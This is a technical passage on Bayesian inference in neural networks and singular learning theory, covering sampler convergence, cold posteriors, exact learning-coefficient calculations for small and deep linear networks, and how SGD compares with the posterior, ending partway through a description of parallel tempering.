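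Larger networks have too many copies for any chain to visit them all. A layer of 16 interchangeable units has about 2 × 10^13 orderings, compared with 720 CIFAR-10 samples in all. Missing some copies doesn't harm a test of the theory, because every copy has the same loss and the same local learning coefficient. But R-hat can be large either because the chains are in different copies or because they are in regions that are not copies of each other, and it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Regions with different learning coefficients could even give similar predictions.

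Small R-hat values for individual weights are also weak evidence that the chains have mixed. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. Chains in different regions of weight space could agree on the mean and variance of such a weight because the data hardly constrain it individually.

This wide spread alone cannot show that the network is singular. In a regular model with plenty of data, each weight's spread would shrink as 1/√n, but the IMDB network has many more weights than there are reviews. Linear regression with many more weights than data points would also leave most weights nearly as uncertain as the prior did.

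The samples give good evidence that the posterior is not a single Gaussian peak. Izmailov and colleagues took three samples from one CIFAR-10 chain and plotted the posterior density on the plane through them. Each sample lay on what looked like a separate peak. Since HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, they infer that paths outside the plane connect these peaks. This fits singular learning theory's picture of extended, connected sets of good weights, although it doesn't measure the volume of those sets.

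### Disagreement on corrupted images

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) tested the released CIFAR-10 chains on corrupted images. They averaged the predictions within each chain and counted how often all three chains chose the same class. The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% under some corruptions, such as added noise or blur. The chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, and the second chain was less accurate than the other two on every corruption.

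To see whether the small number of samples could explain this, Sharma and colleagues made artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. The artificial chains' predictions agreed on more than 94% of images for every dataset. Sharma and colleagues concluded that each real chain had explored only part of the range of predictions the posterior allows.

Resampling probably makes the variation within a chain look too small, because successive samples may be correlated and an artificial chain can only contain networks that the original chain visited. The three chains might therefore agree if they ran for much longer. Even so, the existing samples depend on where each chain started.

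The original results on ordinary images already pointed to some disagreement between chains. When Izmailov and colleagues compared one chain with the other two combined, the top prediction matched on 94.0% of test images and 86.0% of corrupted images. Agreement on the test set is thus a fairly weak check, because the training data constrain predictions on similar images much more than predictions on unusual ones.

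Accuracy is an even weaker check, because a sampler can predict better than HMC while being further from the distribution it is supposed to sample. SGLD reached 89.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and HMC reached 89.6%, but their top predictions agreed on only 91.5% of images. On corrupted images, SGLD was correct 78.8% of the time and HMC 70.9%.

### Cold posteriors, and which posterior a sampler measures

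A dispute about temperature shows how easy it is to measure the wrong posterior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used a small-batch Langevin method with momentum to sample the weights of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM on IMDB. At temperature T = 1, which is the ordinary posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by gradient descent. Predictions on CIFAR-10 improved greatly below T = 1/10 and remained better than at T = 1 down to T = 1/10,000. They called this the cold posterior effect.

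Sampling at T = 1/10 is like counting every data point ten times. If Bayesian inference with the right model and prior gives good predictions, this should not help. Wenzel and colleagues therefore suspected a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the sampler. They checked the sampler by comparing statistics of the simulated momentum with their known values, and by comparing the sampler with HMC on small networks with synthetic data. The two samplers agreed there, and T = 1 was best.

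Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wenzel's code and found that the effect depended on data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

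Cooling improved performance when the data was augmented and reduced it otherwise, whichever normalisation the network used. Of the six temperatures tested with HMC on IMDB, without augmentation, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. Wenzel's code, run with its default settings, reached 85.5% at T = 1, compared with the 81% that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

This is strong evidence about the original CIFAR-10 result, but augmentation is not the only possible cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with curation, augmentation or the prior alone. Curation means keeping only examples with clear labels, which makes the labels more informative than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that the conditions that produce it have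 been hard to identify. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior fits the data less closely than it should.

Data augmentation makes the sample size n ambiguous in a test of singular learning theory, because fifty altered copies of a photograph contain more information than one photograph but less than fifty independent ones. At a fixed β, the estimate of λ is proportional to n, so using an effective n ten times larger makes the estimate ten times larger.

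The temperature can also be ambiguous. Both groups raised the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T, whereas Watanabe's tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to a power, β. With a Gaussian prior, their procedure is equivalent to setting β = 1/T and multiplying the prior variance by T. Small-batch samplers add a further error. Izmailov and colleagues expect large steps and batch noise to spread the samples too widely, so a run nominally at T = 1 may effectively be at a higher temperature.

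### Larger networks since 2021

Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it now takes about as long as ordinary training if each chain starts from a trained network. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports a full-batch sampler up to ten times faster than earlier methods. Small-batch versions have made sampling feasible for larger networks, and Sommer and Rügamer collect results for several. The scores below are average log probabilities of the correct test labels, so higher is better.

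| Network | Weights | Data | Score without sampling | Score with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | −0.56 | −0.31 |

The first two comparisons are with ensembles of separately trained networks, and the third is with a network whose weights are averaged over the course of training. Sommer and Rügamer also list the language model Llama 3, for which the sampler varied 218 million of the 8 billion weights. Sampling made the model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but slightly worse at predicting English text.

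These results show that sampling is useful for prediction. They give little evidence of how close the samples are to the posterior, because none of the listed networks has a known posterior to compare them with.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, developed the sampler behind the first two rows and tested its components on problems with known answers. It simulates a particle that moves at constant speed, so the gradient changes only its direction. The random error in small-batch gradients replaces added noise. They prove that, in continuous time, this gives the right distribution if the error is equally large in all directions, but generally not otherwise. Real gradient errors are very uneven, so the sampler rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. An exact version would need a further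 correction term, which they omit because it would take too much computation.

In one test, the target was a ten-dimensional Gaussian and the gradient noise was correlated across dimensions. The error measure was the squared error in the average of each squared coordinate, divided by the variance of that squared coordinate. It was 0.50 without rescaling and 0.055 with it, compared with 0.19 for SGLD and 0.0001 for a full-batch sampler. Rescaling helped, but even in ten dimensions the small-batch sampler was far less accurate than the full-batch one.

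Most of the new samplers also leave out the accept-or-reject test. Sommer and Rügamer defend this by arguing that the test rejects too many proposals in high dimensions, and that a poor starting point or too few samples usually causes more error than the step size does. This trade-off is reasonable for prediction but riskier for estimating λ, because the estimate multiplies any error in the average loss by nβ. With n = 50,000 and β = 1/log n, a bias of 0.001 in the loss changes the estimate by 4.6.

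Starting chains from trained networks can misrepresent how much posterior probability each region has. If ten chains stay near ten solutions and contribute equally many samples, each region gets a tenth of the total, whatever its true share of the posterior. Yet if the free energies of two regions differ by 5 units, the region with the lower free energy should have about 150 times the posterior probability of the other. The equally weighted samples would not show this difference, so they cannot be used to test whether the posterior favours the regions that the free energy formula predicts.

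Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for these networks within a realistic budget. They consider R-hat computed on weights uninformative and warn that checks on predictions can score chains well for being misleadingly similar. The open problems they list are better diagnostics, wider exploration of the posterior, and ways to compress large collections of samples.

### What the samples can test

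The HMC samples are informative about the shape of the posterior and its predictions at one dataset size, but they do not give λ. The main CIFAR-10 run used n = 40,960 and β = 1, and estimating λ from the slope of the free energy against log n requires more than one value of n. The test loss does not give λ/n either, because it also includes the unknown loss of the best possible weights.

The scaled excess loss doesn't work at β = 1 either. For example, in a regular model that can represent the truth, the average sampled loss is about d/(2n) above the lowest loss on the training data. That lowest loss is on average about d/(2n) below L_n(w0), because the best-fitting weights adapt to noise in the data. The two differences cancel, so the expected gap between the sampled loss and L_n(w0) is about zero even though λ = d/2. At β = 1/log n the first difference is log n times larger and the second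 is unchanged, which is why Watanabe's estimate uses that temperature.

Sampling at two temperatures near T = log n would avoid the need to know w0. The average of nL_n should rise by about λ for each unit of T, so the difference between the two averages, divided by the difference in T, gives λ. The IMDB runs come close to this by accident. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, so log n is about 10, and the six temperatures included T = 10 and T = 3. But each run was a single chain of 40 samples, and the effective prior variance was 1/5 at T = 10 and 3/50 at T = 3, so any difference in average loss would reflect the change in prior as well as temperature.

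A proper measurement would keep the prior fixed, temper only the likelihood and run several chains at each temperature. For the CIFAR-10 network, a run as long as the original would occupy all 512 TPUs for about 12 days per temperature, or somewhat less at high temperatures, where the sampler can take larger steps. Measuring the free energy at one dataset size would take a series of such runs between β = 0 and β = 1, and measuring its slope would mean repeating the series at other sizes.

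## What does a network with one or two weights show, where the posterior can be integrated directly?

The posterior of a network with two weights can reduce to an integral done by hand, without a sampler. The example here is y = abx + noise, which multiplies the input x by one weight and then the other. Replacing a and b with matrices gives the deep linear networks on which researchers check estimates of λ.

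Let the inputs be +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise be Gaussian with variance one, and the prior be uniform over the square where the weights a and b both lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the true function is zero, so y is pure noise. The excess loss, averaged over all possible data, is then K = a²b²/2.

*Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) describes a change of variable from Watanabe that turns the loss of the one-unit tanh network on pure noise into the same form, up to a constant factor. The two networks therefore have the same λ and m.

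### The evidence as a one-dimensional integral

The weights affect the predictions only through their product u = ab. For a given a, the prior makes u uniform between −|a| and |a|, with density 1/(2|a|). Averaging this over all a with |a| > |u| gives u a prior density of −½ log|u|, which rises slowly to infinity at zero. With the averaged loss in place of the sample loss, the evidence is

Z(n) = ∫ −½ log|u| exp(−nu²/2) du, with u running from −1 to 1.

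Now put u = s/√n, so that −log|u| becomes ½ log n − log|s|. The integral over s is a standard one, and up to an error of about exp(−n/2),

Z(n) = ½ √(π/(2n)) (log n + 1.27)

The 1.27 is Euler's constant (0.577) plus log 2. The theory predicts that the evidence shrinks as n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), so here λ = ½ and m = 2. In a regular model with two weights, such as y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise with independent inputs, the evidence shrinks as 1/n, so λ = d/2 = 1 and m = 1. At n = 1,000,000, the evidence is about 0.0095 for the singular network and 0.0000016 for the regular model.

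Bhattacharya and colleagues show neatly where λ and m come from. If a and b are uniform, −log a² and −log b² each have an exponential distribution with rate ½, and their sum has a gamma distribution with rate λ = ½ and shape m = 2. They extend this argument to any product of powers and prove upper and lower bounds on the evidence that hold at finite n, though with unspecified constants.

### Why an exact posterior still gives the wrong λ

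The derivative of −log Z with respect to n is the posterior average of K. Multiplying by n gives the scaled excess loss, which should tend to λ:

nE[K] = ½ − 1/(log n + 1.27)

The measured λ is 0.378 at n = 1,000 and 0.434 at n = 1,000,000. The second value is still 13% too low, even with no sampling error. Getting within 1% would take about 10^86 data points.

The logarithm in the prior density of u causes the shortfall. If that density were flat near zero, u would have a Gaussian posterior and nE[K] would be exactly ½. Because the density is higher near zero, the posterior favours smaller values of u, where the loss is lower. As n grows, the posterior covers a narrower range of u around zero, and the relative variation of the density across that range shrinks, but only as 1/log n.

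Most of the error disappears if the fit includes m. The general formula implies that nE[K] is roughly λ − (m−1)/log n. Setting m = 2 and adding 1/log n back gives 0.523 at n = 1,000 and 0.506 at n = 1,000,000, so the error at a million falls from 13% to about 1%. Correcting for the log log n term similarly changes the free energy's average slope against log n between those two sizes from 0.411 to 0.512. A fit that also adds an unknown constant to log n would recover ½ almost exactly, because the formula for nE[K] has that form.

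Comparing the average loss at two temperatures has the same problem, and so does using the variance of the loss, on which *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) bases an estimator. For this network at n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, the scaled average loss is 0.420. The slope of the average loss with temperature and β² times the variance of the loss are both 0.413.

The same logarithm affects WBIC, the average of nL_n at β = 1/log n. Watanabe showed that this average equals the free energy at exactly one temperature, which approaches log n as n grows. Here, at n = 1,000,000, that temperature is about 11, while log n is 13.8, so WBIC overestimates the free energy by about 1.1.

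### What changes with a real dataset

These calculations used the averaged loss, but an actual dataset has a noisy one. For this network, the noise enters through a single number, ξ = (x₁y₁ + … + x_n y_n)/√n, which has a standard Gaussian distribution. The sample loss satisfies

nL_n(w) − nL_n(w0) = nu²/2 − √n ξu

The posterior of u is therefore a Gaussian centred at ξ/√n with standard deviation 1/√n, multiplied by −log|u|. Computing it still takes only a one-dimensional integral, so the posterior for any particular dataset is also known exactly.

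At β = 1/log n, the usual estimate of λ averages about 0.29 over datasets of size 1,000 and 0.39 over datasets of size 1,000,000. This is lower than before, partly because tempering replaces n with nβ in the logarithmic correction, which makes the correction larger. The noise also lowers the estimate by about βξ²/2, because weights that fit the noise have a lower sample loss than w0. In the regular model, only the noise lowers the estimate, which averages 0.93 instead of 1 at n = 1,000,000.

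The estimate also varies between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 at n = 1,000,000, below the 0.13 that Watanabe's general bound allows. The variation is small because noise that improves the fit for one sign of ab worsens it equally for the other, so the largest random term cancels. Watanabe calls models with this symmetry "odd". If the prior allowed only positive a and b, λ and m would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise to about 0.1.

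The Bayes generalisation error has a similar logarithmic correction. The error multiplied by n, averaged over datasets, is about 0.37 at n = 1,000 and 0.43 at n = 1,000,000. Both values are far below the 1 expected for a regular model with two weights. A sample of n = 1,000 is therefore already enough to see the theory's most important qualitative prediction, that the singular network generalises better than a regular model with the same number of weights, but not to determine the precise value of λ.

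*Dead Directions* (2026) points out that the gap between training and test loss depends on a different constant from λ, the singular fluctuation ν. The two happen to be equal for the network abx, but the gap could not be used to measure λ in a test on some other model.

### A posterior shaped like a cross

The posterior over a and b is cross-shaped, like that of the one-unit tanh network. With the averaged loss, a has a standard deviation of 2/√n where b = 0.5 and 20/√n where b = 0.05. Each weight has mean zero, and by symmetry their correlation is also zero, but they are strongly dependent because b must be small when a is large.

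The variance of each weight is 1/(log n + 1.27). The standard deviation of a is therefore 0.31 at n = 10,000 and still 0.26 at n = 1,000,000, whereas in the regular model it falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The data determine the product ab very precisely but leave each weight almost as uncertain as before.

A Gaussian with the same means, variances and correlation describes this posterior very badly. At n = 10,000, nK averages about 45 under the Gaussian and 0.40 under the true posterior. The Gaussian puts most of its probability between the arms, where both weights are moderately large and the fit is poor.

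Away from the crossing point, the loss around each arm is a quadratic valley. Near a = 0.5, b = 0, for example, it is curved in b and flat in a, with a local learning coefficient of ½ and a multiplicity m of 1. Only the crossing point has m = 2. *Automated Analytic Asymptotic Evaluation of the Marginal Likelihood for Latent Models* (2012) describes the same geometry in Bayesian networks with hidden variables, where quadratic approximations work on each surface of best-fitting parameters but fail where two surfaces intersect.

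Checking samplers against the known λ can therefore make a worse sampler seem more accurate. Suppose a chain gets stuck on one arm and only visits weights with a between 0.5 and 1. With the averaged loss at n = 1,000, it would give an estimate of 0.500 for λ, while a perfect sampler that explored the whole posterior would give 0.378. The stuck chain misses the logarithmic correction because it never reaches the crossing point that causes it.

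An approximation to the posterior can have the wrong shape everywhere and still give the right λ. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove this for mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a distribution in which all the weights are independent. For losses that are products of powers, its estimate of the free energy has the correct λ log n term, with an error of at most order log log n, even though the weights are far from independent under the true posterior.

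### An almost singular model

In the product network, the measured λ is too low because of a slow correction to the right limit. It can also be wrong because n is too small for the limit to matter yet. The simplest example has one weight and the excess loss

K = w⁴ + δw²

with δ small and positive. This loss arises if the network is y = √2 w²x and the true function is −(δ/√2)x. The network can only produce slopes of zero or more, so it cannot quite match the truth, and its best choice is w = 0.

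When δ = 0, the loss is w⁴ and λ = ¼. This agrees with Pepin Lehalleur's rule that λ at an isolated minimum is the number of weights divided by the degree of the loss. For any positive δ, however small, the loss is approximately quadratic near w = 0, so the model is regular and λ = ½.

The quadratic term δw² has little effect on the posterior until the posterior is narrow enough. With the averaged loss, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nw⁴ − nδw²). Setting w = t/n^(1/4) turns this into exp(−t⁴ − δ√n t²), so n and δ affect its shape only through δ√n. The value of nE[K] is close to ¼ when δ√n is much less than one, because the quartic term dominates, and close to ½ when δ√n is much greater than one, because the quadratic term dominates. The change happens around n = 1/δ², which is a million for δ = 0.001.

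The table gives nE[K] for both examples. The true λ is ½ in each case.

| n | y = abx | K = w⁴ + 0.001w² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.378 | 0.255 |
| 10,000 | 0.405 | 0.266 |
| 100,000 | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.434 | 0.367 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.442 | 0.454 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.449 | 0.493 |

Someone with only 10,000 data points would conclude that the one-weight model is singular, with λ = ¼. For most purposes at that sample size, this would be more useful than the correct answer, which is that the model is regular. The Laplace approximation is correct for this model in the limit, but at n = 1,000 it overestimates the evidence by a factor of about 5.6.

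None of this contradicts the free energy formula. For large n, the free energy above the baseline is ½ log n + ½ log δ plus a fixed number. Since ½ log δ doesn't depend on n, it falls within the formula's constant-order error. With δ = 0.001 it is −3.5, which cancels ½ log n at n = 1,000.

The product network can be almost singular too. If the true function is 0.001x instead of zero, the best weights lie on the hyperbola ab = 0.001, which has no crossing point, so m is 1 instead of 2. But until n is around a million, the posterior still looks much like the cross ab = 0. Whether large networks have many near-singularities like this is a central question in the dispute over realistic data sizes.

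### A procedure for testing the theory

The two examples suggest how to test the theory on any model, including models that need a sampler.

1. Generate the data from a known function, and find λ and m by algebra. Knowing the function also gives the baseline loss L_n(w0). Using the lowest loss on the sample instead can shift the results, and Watanabe warns that in singular models the gap between the two, multiplied by n, can be much larger than d/2.

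2. Vary n or β over several decades. With the averaged loss, the tempered posterior depends only on the product nβ, so lowering β at a fixed n has the same effect as using fewer data points. With real data, β should stay small, because the noise shifts the estimate by an amount proportional to β. A single value of n is not enough. For example, a measurement of 0.43 could come from λ = 0.43 with m = 1 or from λ = 0.5 with m = 2.

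3. Fit λ and m together, and look at how the measurements change with n. Under a logarithmic correction, each extra decade of data raises the measured λ by less than the one before. In the table, the product network rises by 0.027 in the first decade and 0.017 in the second. The almost singular model rises by 0.011, then 0.031, then 0.070. Growing increments mean that the data have not yet reached the range where the limit applies, so extrapolating from them would be a mistake.

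4. Average over many datasets. In a regular model, the free energy of one dataset varies around its trend like half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes. In the product network it varies by about 0.6, so a slope measured from one dataset of 1,000 points and another of 1,000,000 would have an error of about 0.13. The logarithmic correction to that slope is only 0.09. At β = 1/log n, measuring the increase in the estimate of λ between n = 100,000 and n = 1,000,000 to within a fifth would take roughly 240 datasets of each size.

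5. Run the same code on a regular model with the same number of weights. For y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, the exact value of nE[K] is already 0.98 at n = 10 and is indistinguishable from 1 at n = 100. If the measurements for the regular model don't approach d/2, the fault lies in the sampler, the baseline or the temperature, and the results for the singular model are not evidence about the theory.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly at a chosen point for two-weight models with polynomial losses, so the algebra in the first step no longer has to be done separately for each model. The algorithm repeatedly shifts one weight by a power of the other until λ can be read from the polynomial's exponents, and the paper proves a limit on the number of shifts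 needed.

The algorithm was tested on networks that apply the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer, with its entries built from two underlying weights. When the activation function squares its input, λ at the origin falls from ¾ with one layer to 3/124 with five. SGLD underestimated λ every time, by 9.7% with one layer and 75% with five.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that they used only one sampler setting and that such estimates are sensitive to the settings. The chains may have been too short. With a step size of 10^(−5) and 10,000 steps, the added noise alone would move a weight by only about 0.3, while the flat region around the origin widens as layers are added.

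The comparison also does not separate the sampler's error from the error that an exact posterior would have at the same n and β. For the product network, the exact posterior's error is 16% at n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n. For a network with two weights, integrating the tempered posterior on a grid would show how much of each shortfall is due to SGLD.

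## Which larger networks have posteriors that can be solved, counted or provably sampled?

A grid can handle two weights and, with a long computation, perhaps six. An exact answer for a larger network requires special structure that eliminates most of the integral. Several kinds of network have such structure, but many of them violate a condition that singular learning theory depends on, usually that the network stays fixed while the amount of data grows.

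### Infinitely wide networks

Take a network with H hidden units and scale its output by 1/√H:

f(x) = (a_1 tanh(b_1·x) + … + a_H tanh(b_H·x)) / √H

If the weights have independent Gaussian priors, f(x) is a sum of H independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as H goes to infinity, which means that the limiting prior over functions is a Gaussian process. Its covariance k(x, x′) is the prior average of a² tanh(b·x) tanh(b·x′), and deeper networks have a similar formula applied layer by layer.

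With Gaussian noise of variance one, the evidence then has a closed form:

log Z_n = −½ yᵀ(K + I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + I) − (n/2) log 2π

Here K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the training inputs. The predictive distribution is also Gaussian, with an equally simple formula. The amount of computation depends on n instead of the number of weights. For n = 10,000, it is about 10^12 arithmetic operations, which is easy for a modern computer.

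This is the posterior over functions, and we can learn little about the weights from it. Each weight contributes only about 1/√H to the output, so the network can fit the data while each weight moves only about 1/√H from its value drawn from the prior. Over such short distances, the output is almost linear in the weights. The infinite network therefore behaves like linear regression on a fixed set of features, which is a regular model. Other scalings let the weights move even at infinite width, as in the mean-field solution for networks that learn modular addition, but their equations are much harder to solve.

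### Deep linear networks of finite size

Deep linear networks remain singular at finite width, and for some of them the evidence is known exactly. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) solves the one-output case for any depth, any layer widths and any full-rank training inputs.

Such a network computes f(x) = θ·x, where the vector θ is the product of all the weight matrices. Suppose there are N inputs and L hidden layers of width H, and the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance σ² divided by the number of units feeding into it. A random Gaussian matrix turns a vector into a Gaussian vector whose size is proportional to the length of the original, so each hidden layer contributes only one random factor to θ. This gives θ = s g, where g is a vector of N standard Gaussians and

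s² = (σ²/N) × (σ²χ²_1/H) × … × (σ²χ²_L/H)

Each χ²_ℓ is a sum of H squared standard Gaussians. The integral over millions of weights reduces to an average over the single number s.

Hanin and Zlokapa study noiseless interpolation. They let β go to infinity with the data held fixed, so that only weights that fit every data point exactly remain. The number of data points n can be at most N, because with more data than inputs only one θ can fit. Let θ* be the shortest vector that fits the data. Up to a factor that is the same for every network, the evidence is the average over s of

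s^(−n) exp(−|θ*|²/(2s²))

Hanin and Zlokapa express this average as a Meijer G-function, a special function defined by a contour integral of gamma functions. With one input, one hidden unit and one data point, the average reduces to the density of a product of two Gaussian variables. That density grows logarithmically as the product approaches zero, like the prior density of ab in the two-weight network.

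The exact evidence can favour a network with many more weights. With 200 inputs, 100 data points, layers of width 1,000, σ = 1 and |θ*|² = 2, Hanin and Zlokapa's large-size formulas give a log evidence about 38 units higher for ten hidden layers than for one. The data determine θ in only half of all directions, so |θ*|² = 2 suggests that the full θ has a squared length of about 4, compared with an expected value of 1 under the prior. The deeper network has 9 million more weights, which would increase the BIC penalty by about 21 million units, although BIC was not designed for models with more weights than data points.

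Depth helps here because multiplying more random factors spreads the prior over a wider range of scales, which makes an unusually long θ less improbable. If the data had matched the prior's typical scale, depth would have made almost no difference.

The order in which the sizes go to infinity also matters. When the depth and the number of data points are both large but much smaller than the width, Hanin and Zlokapa find that the posterior depends only on nL/H, which they call the effective posterior depth. In the example above, the variance of predictions in directions the data did not cover, relative to the prior variance, depends on it as follows:

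| Effective depth nL/H | Relative variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 3.55 |
| Infinite | 4.00 |

In the Gaussian process limit, where the width goes to infinity first, the effective depth is zero and the network learns nothing about those directions. A network with ten hidden layers and a width of 1,000 has an effective depth of 1 at n = 100, so the infinite-width formula would understate the variance by more than half.

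These results are exact, but they don't test the λ log n term, because n cannot exceed the number of inputs and the network must therefore grow with the data. The limit β → ∞ has its own learning coefficient, which is n/2 for every depth and width as long as the labels are not all zero. This is because fitting n data points exactly puts n independent constraints on the weights. The evidence would shrink as β^(−n/2), but Hanin and Zlokapa's normalisation removes this factor. The 38 units therefore belong entirely to the constant-order term, which the free energy formula leaves unspecified.

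### Adding noise and more data

With noise, n can grow without limit and the average over s still works. For a network with one hidden layer of H units, 100 independent inputs of variance one, and data that are pure noise, the evidence under the averaged loss is the average of (1 + ns²)^(−50) over s. λ is the smaller of H/2 and 50, a special case of the known formula for linear networks. The table gives the scaled excess loss nE[K], which should tend to λ as n grows.

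| n | 10 hidden units | 1,000 hidden units | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.50 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.94 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.99 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Limit (λ) | 5 | 50 | 50 |

The narrow network has 1,010 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 505. Its exact posterior is within about 1% of the singular prediction at n = 1,000, which is roughly one data point per weight. The narrow network converges much faster than the product network abx because it has m = 1. A linear network with exactly 100 hidden units would have m = 2 and would also converge slowly.

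In the table, the narrow network's excess loss at n = 1,000 is about a ninth of the infinite-width network's. The Gaussian process formula describes only the infinite-width limit, so it does not capture this difference. For this problem, a network of width 1,000 already behaves almost like an infinitely wide one.

The fast convergence depends on the true function being exactly zero. For any other linear function, however weak, λ is 50 even for the narrow network. If the signal were weak enough, the measured value would stay near 5 for a long time before rising, as in the almost singular model with one weight.

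*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) extends the exact treatment to several outputs, with noise included. With D outputs, each hidden layer contributes a random D × D matrix instead of a single random factor. The matrix has a Wishart distribution, the distribution of a sum of outer products of Gaussian vectors. Given these matrices, the outputs are Gaussian, so both the prior and the predictive distribution are mixtures of Gaussians with explicit weights.

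The remaining integral has far fewer dimensions than the original. A network with ten outputs and two hidden layers leaves two symmetric 10 × 10 matrices, or 110 numbers, regardless of the layers' widths. This is still too many to integrate on a grid, so one would have to sample the matrices. For convolutional linear networks, the matrices are as large as the input, so the reduction is smaller. As the layers become infinitely wide, the matrices converge to the identity, which recovers the Gaussian process.

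### Counting functions

When the weights are discrete, a count can replace the integral. Suppose f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and each of the three weights is −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 settings, 11 give the zero function, and two give each of the eight other possible functions. Under a uniform prior, the zero function is 5.5 times as likely as any other. This illustrates how Bayesian inference gives higher probability to functions that many settings of the weights can produce.

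A computer can enumerate about a billion weight settings, which is enough for a network with 30 binary weights. With continuous weights, one can instead draw many settings from the prior and count how often each function appears. This works only for common functions, because a million draws will usually miss any function with a probability well below one in a million. There are 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs, so almost all of them are too rare to count this way.

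Counting can show which functions are most probable under the posterior and whether training tends to find the same ones, but it cannot measure a slope in log n. If a network's output is a yes-or-no label, small changes to the weights usually leave all the labels unchanged, so the weights that compute a given function fill a region with positive volume. The volume law then has λ = 0, and once the data have ruled out every other function, the free energy levels off at minus the logarithm of that function's prior probability.

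### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for networks of ordinary size in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each and about 1.9 million weights. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined a function as a labelling of 100 test images, so about 10^30 functions can fit the training data.

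They trained the network a million times with SGD from random starting weights, stopping each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. They then compared each function's frequency across these runs with its estimated posterior probability.

The two sets of frequencies were close. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each total. For those functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only 10^(−30). The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), reported a similar match for Boolean functions.

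Both papers estimated the posterior with the Gaussian process limit instead of the finite network. For squared-error loss, Mingard and colleagues could sample the Gaussian process posterior without further approximation. For the more usual cross-entropy loss, they also needed expectation propagation, which approximates the posterior with a Gaussian. The match was looser for cross-entropy, and they suggest the approximation may be why.

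The agreement on 913 functions may also be weaker evidence than 913 independent comparisons would be. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability from the error rates on individual images. If SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on the few difficult images, they will assign similar probabilities to many functions.

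When they randomised 20% of the training labels and used 50 test images, the match mostly disappeared. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The authors' explanation is that training resembles the posterior only when some functions have so much more volume than others that this outweighs everything else that influences training.

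Test error also depends on the training settings. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, it rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size increased from 32 to 512, even though the posterior was the same. The results are good evidence that, on clean data, training tends to find functions with a high posterior probability. Because the reference is an infinitely wide network, they don't test whether λ explains which functions those are.

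### Parallel tempering for small nonlinear networks

For a small nonlinear network at finite width, the best reference is usually a well-sampled posterior. However, *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that both HMC and the simpler Metropolis algorithm have difficulty leaving a local minimum. Parallel tempering, also called exchange Monte Carlo or replica exchange, addresses this by running chains at several temperatures and swapping their states.

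1. Choose a series of inverse temperatures from β = 0 to β = 1. Start one chain, called a replica, at each.

2. Update every replica with ordinary MCMC on its own tempered posterior.

3. Propose to swap the weights of two neighbouring replicas. If the replica at β has weights w and the one at a larger β′ has weights w′, accept the swap with probability min(1, exp((β′ − β)(nL_n(w′) − nL_n(w)))).

4. Repeat the updates and swaps.

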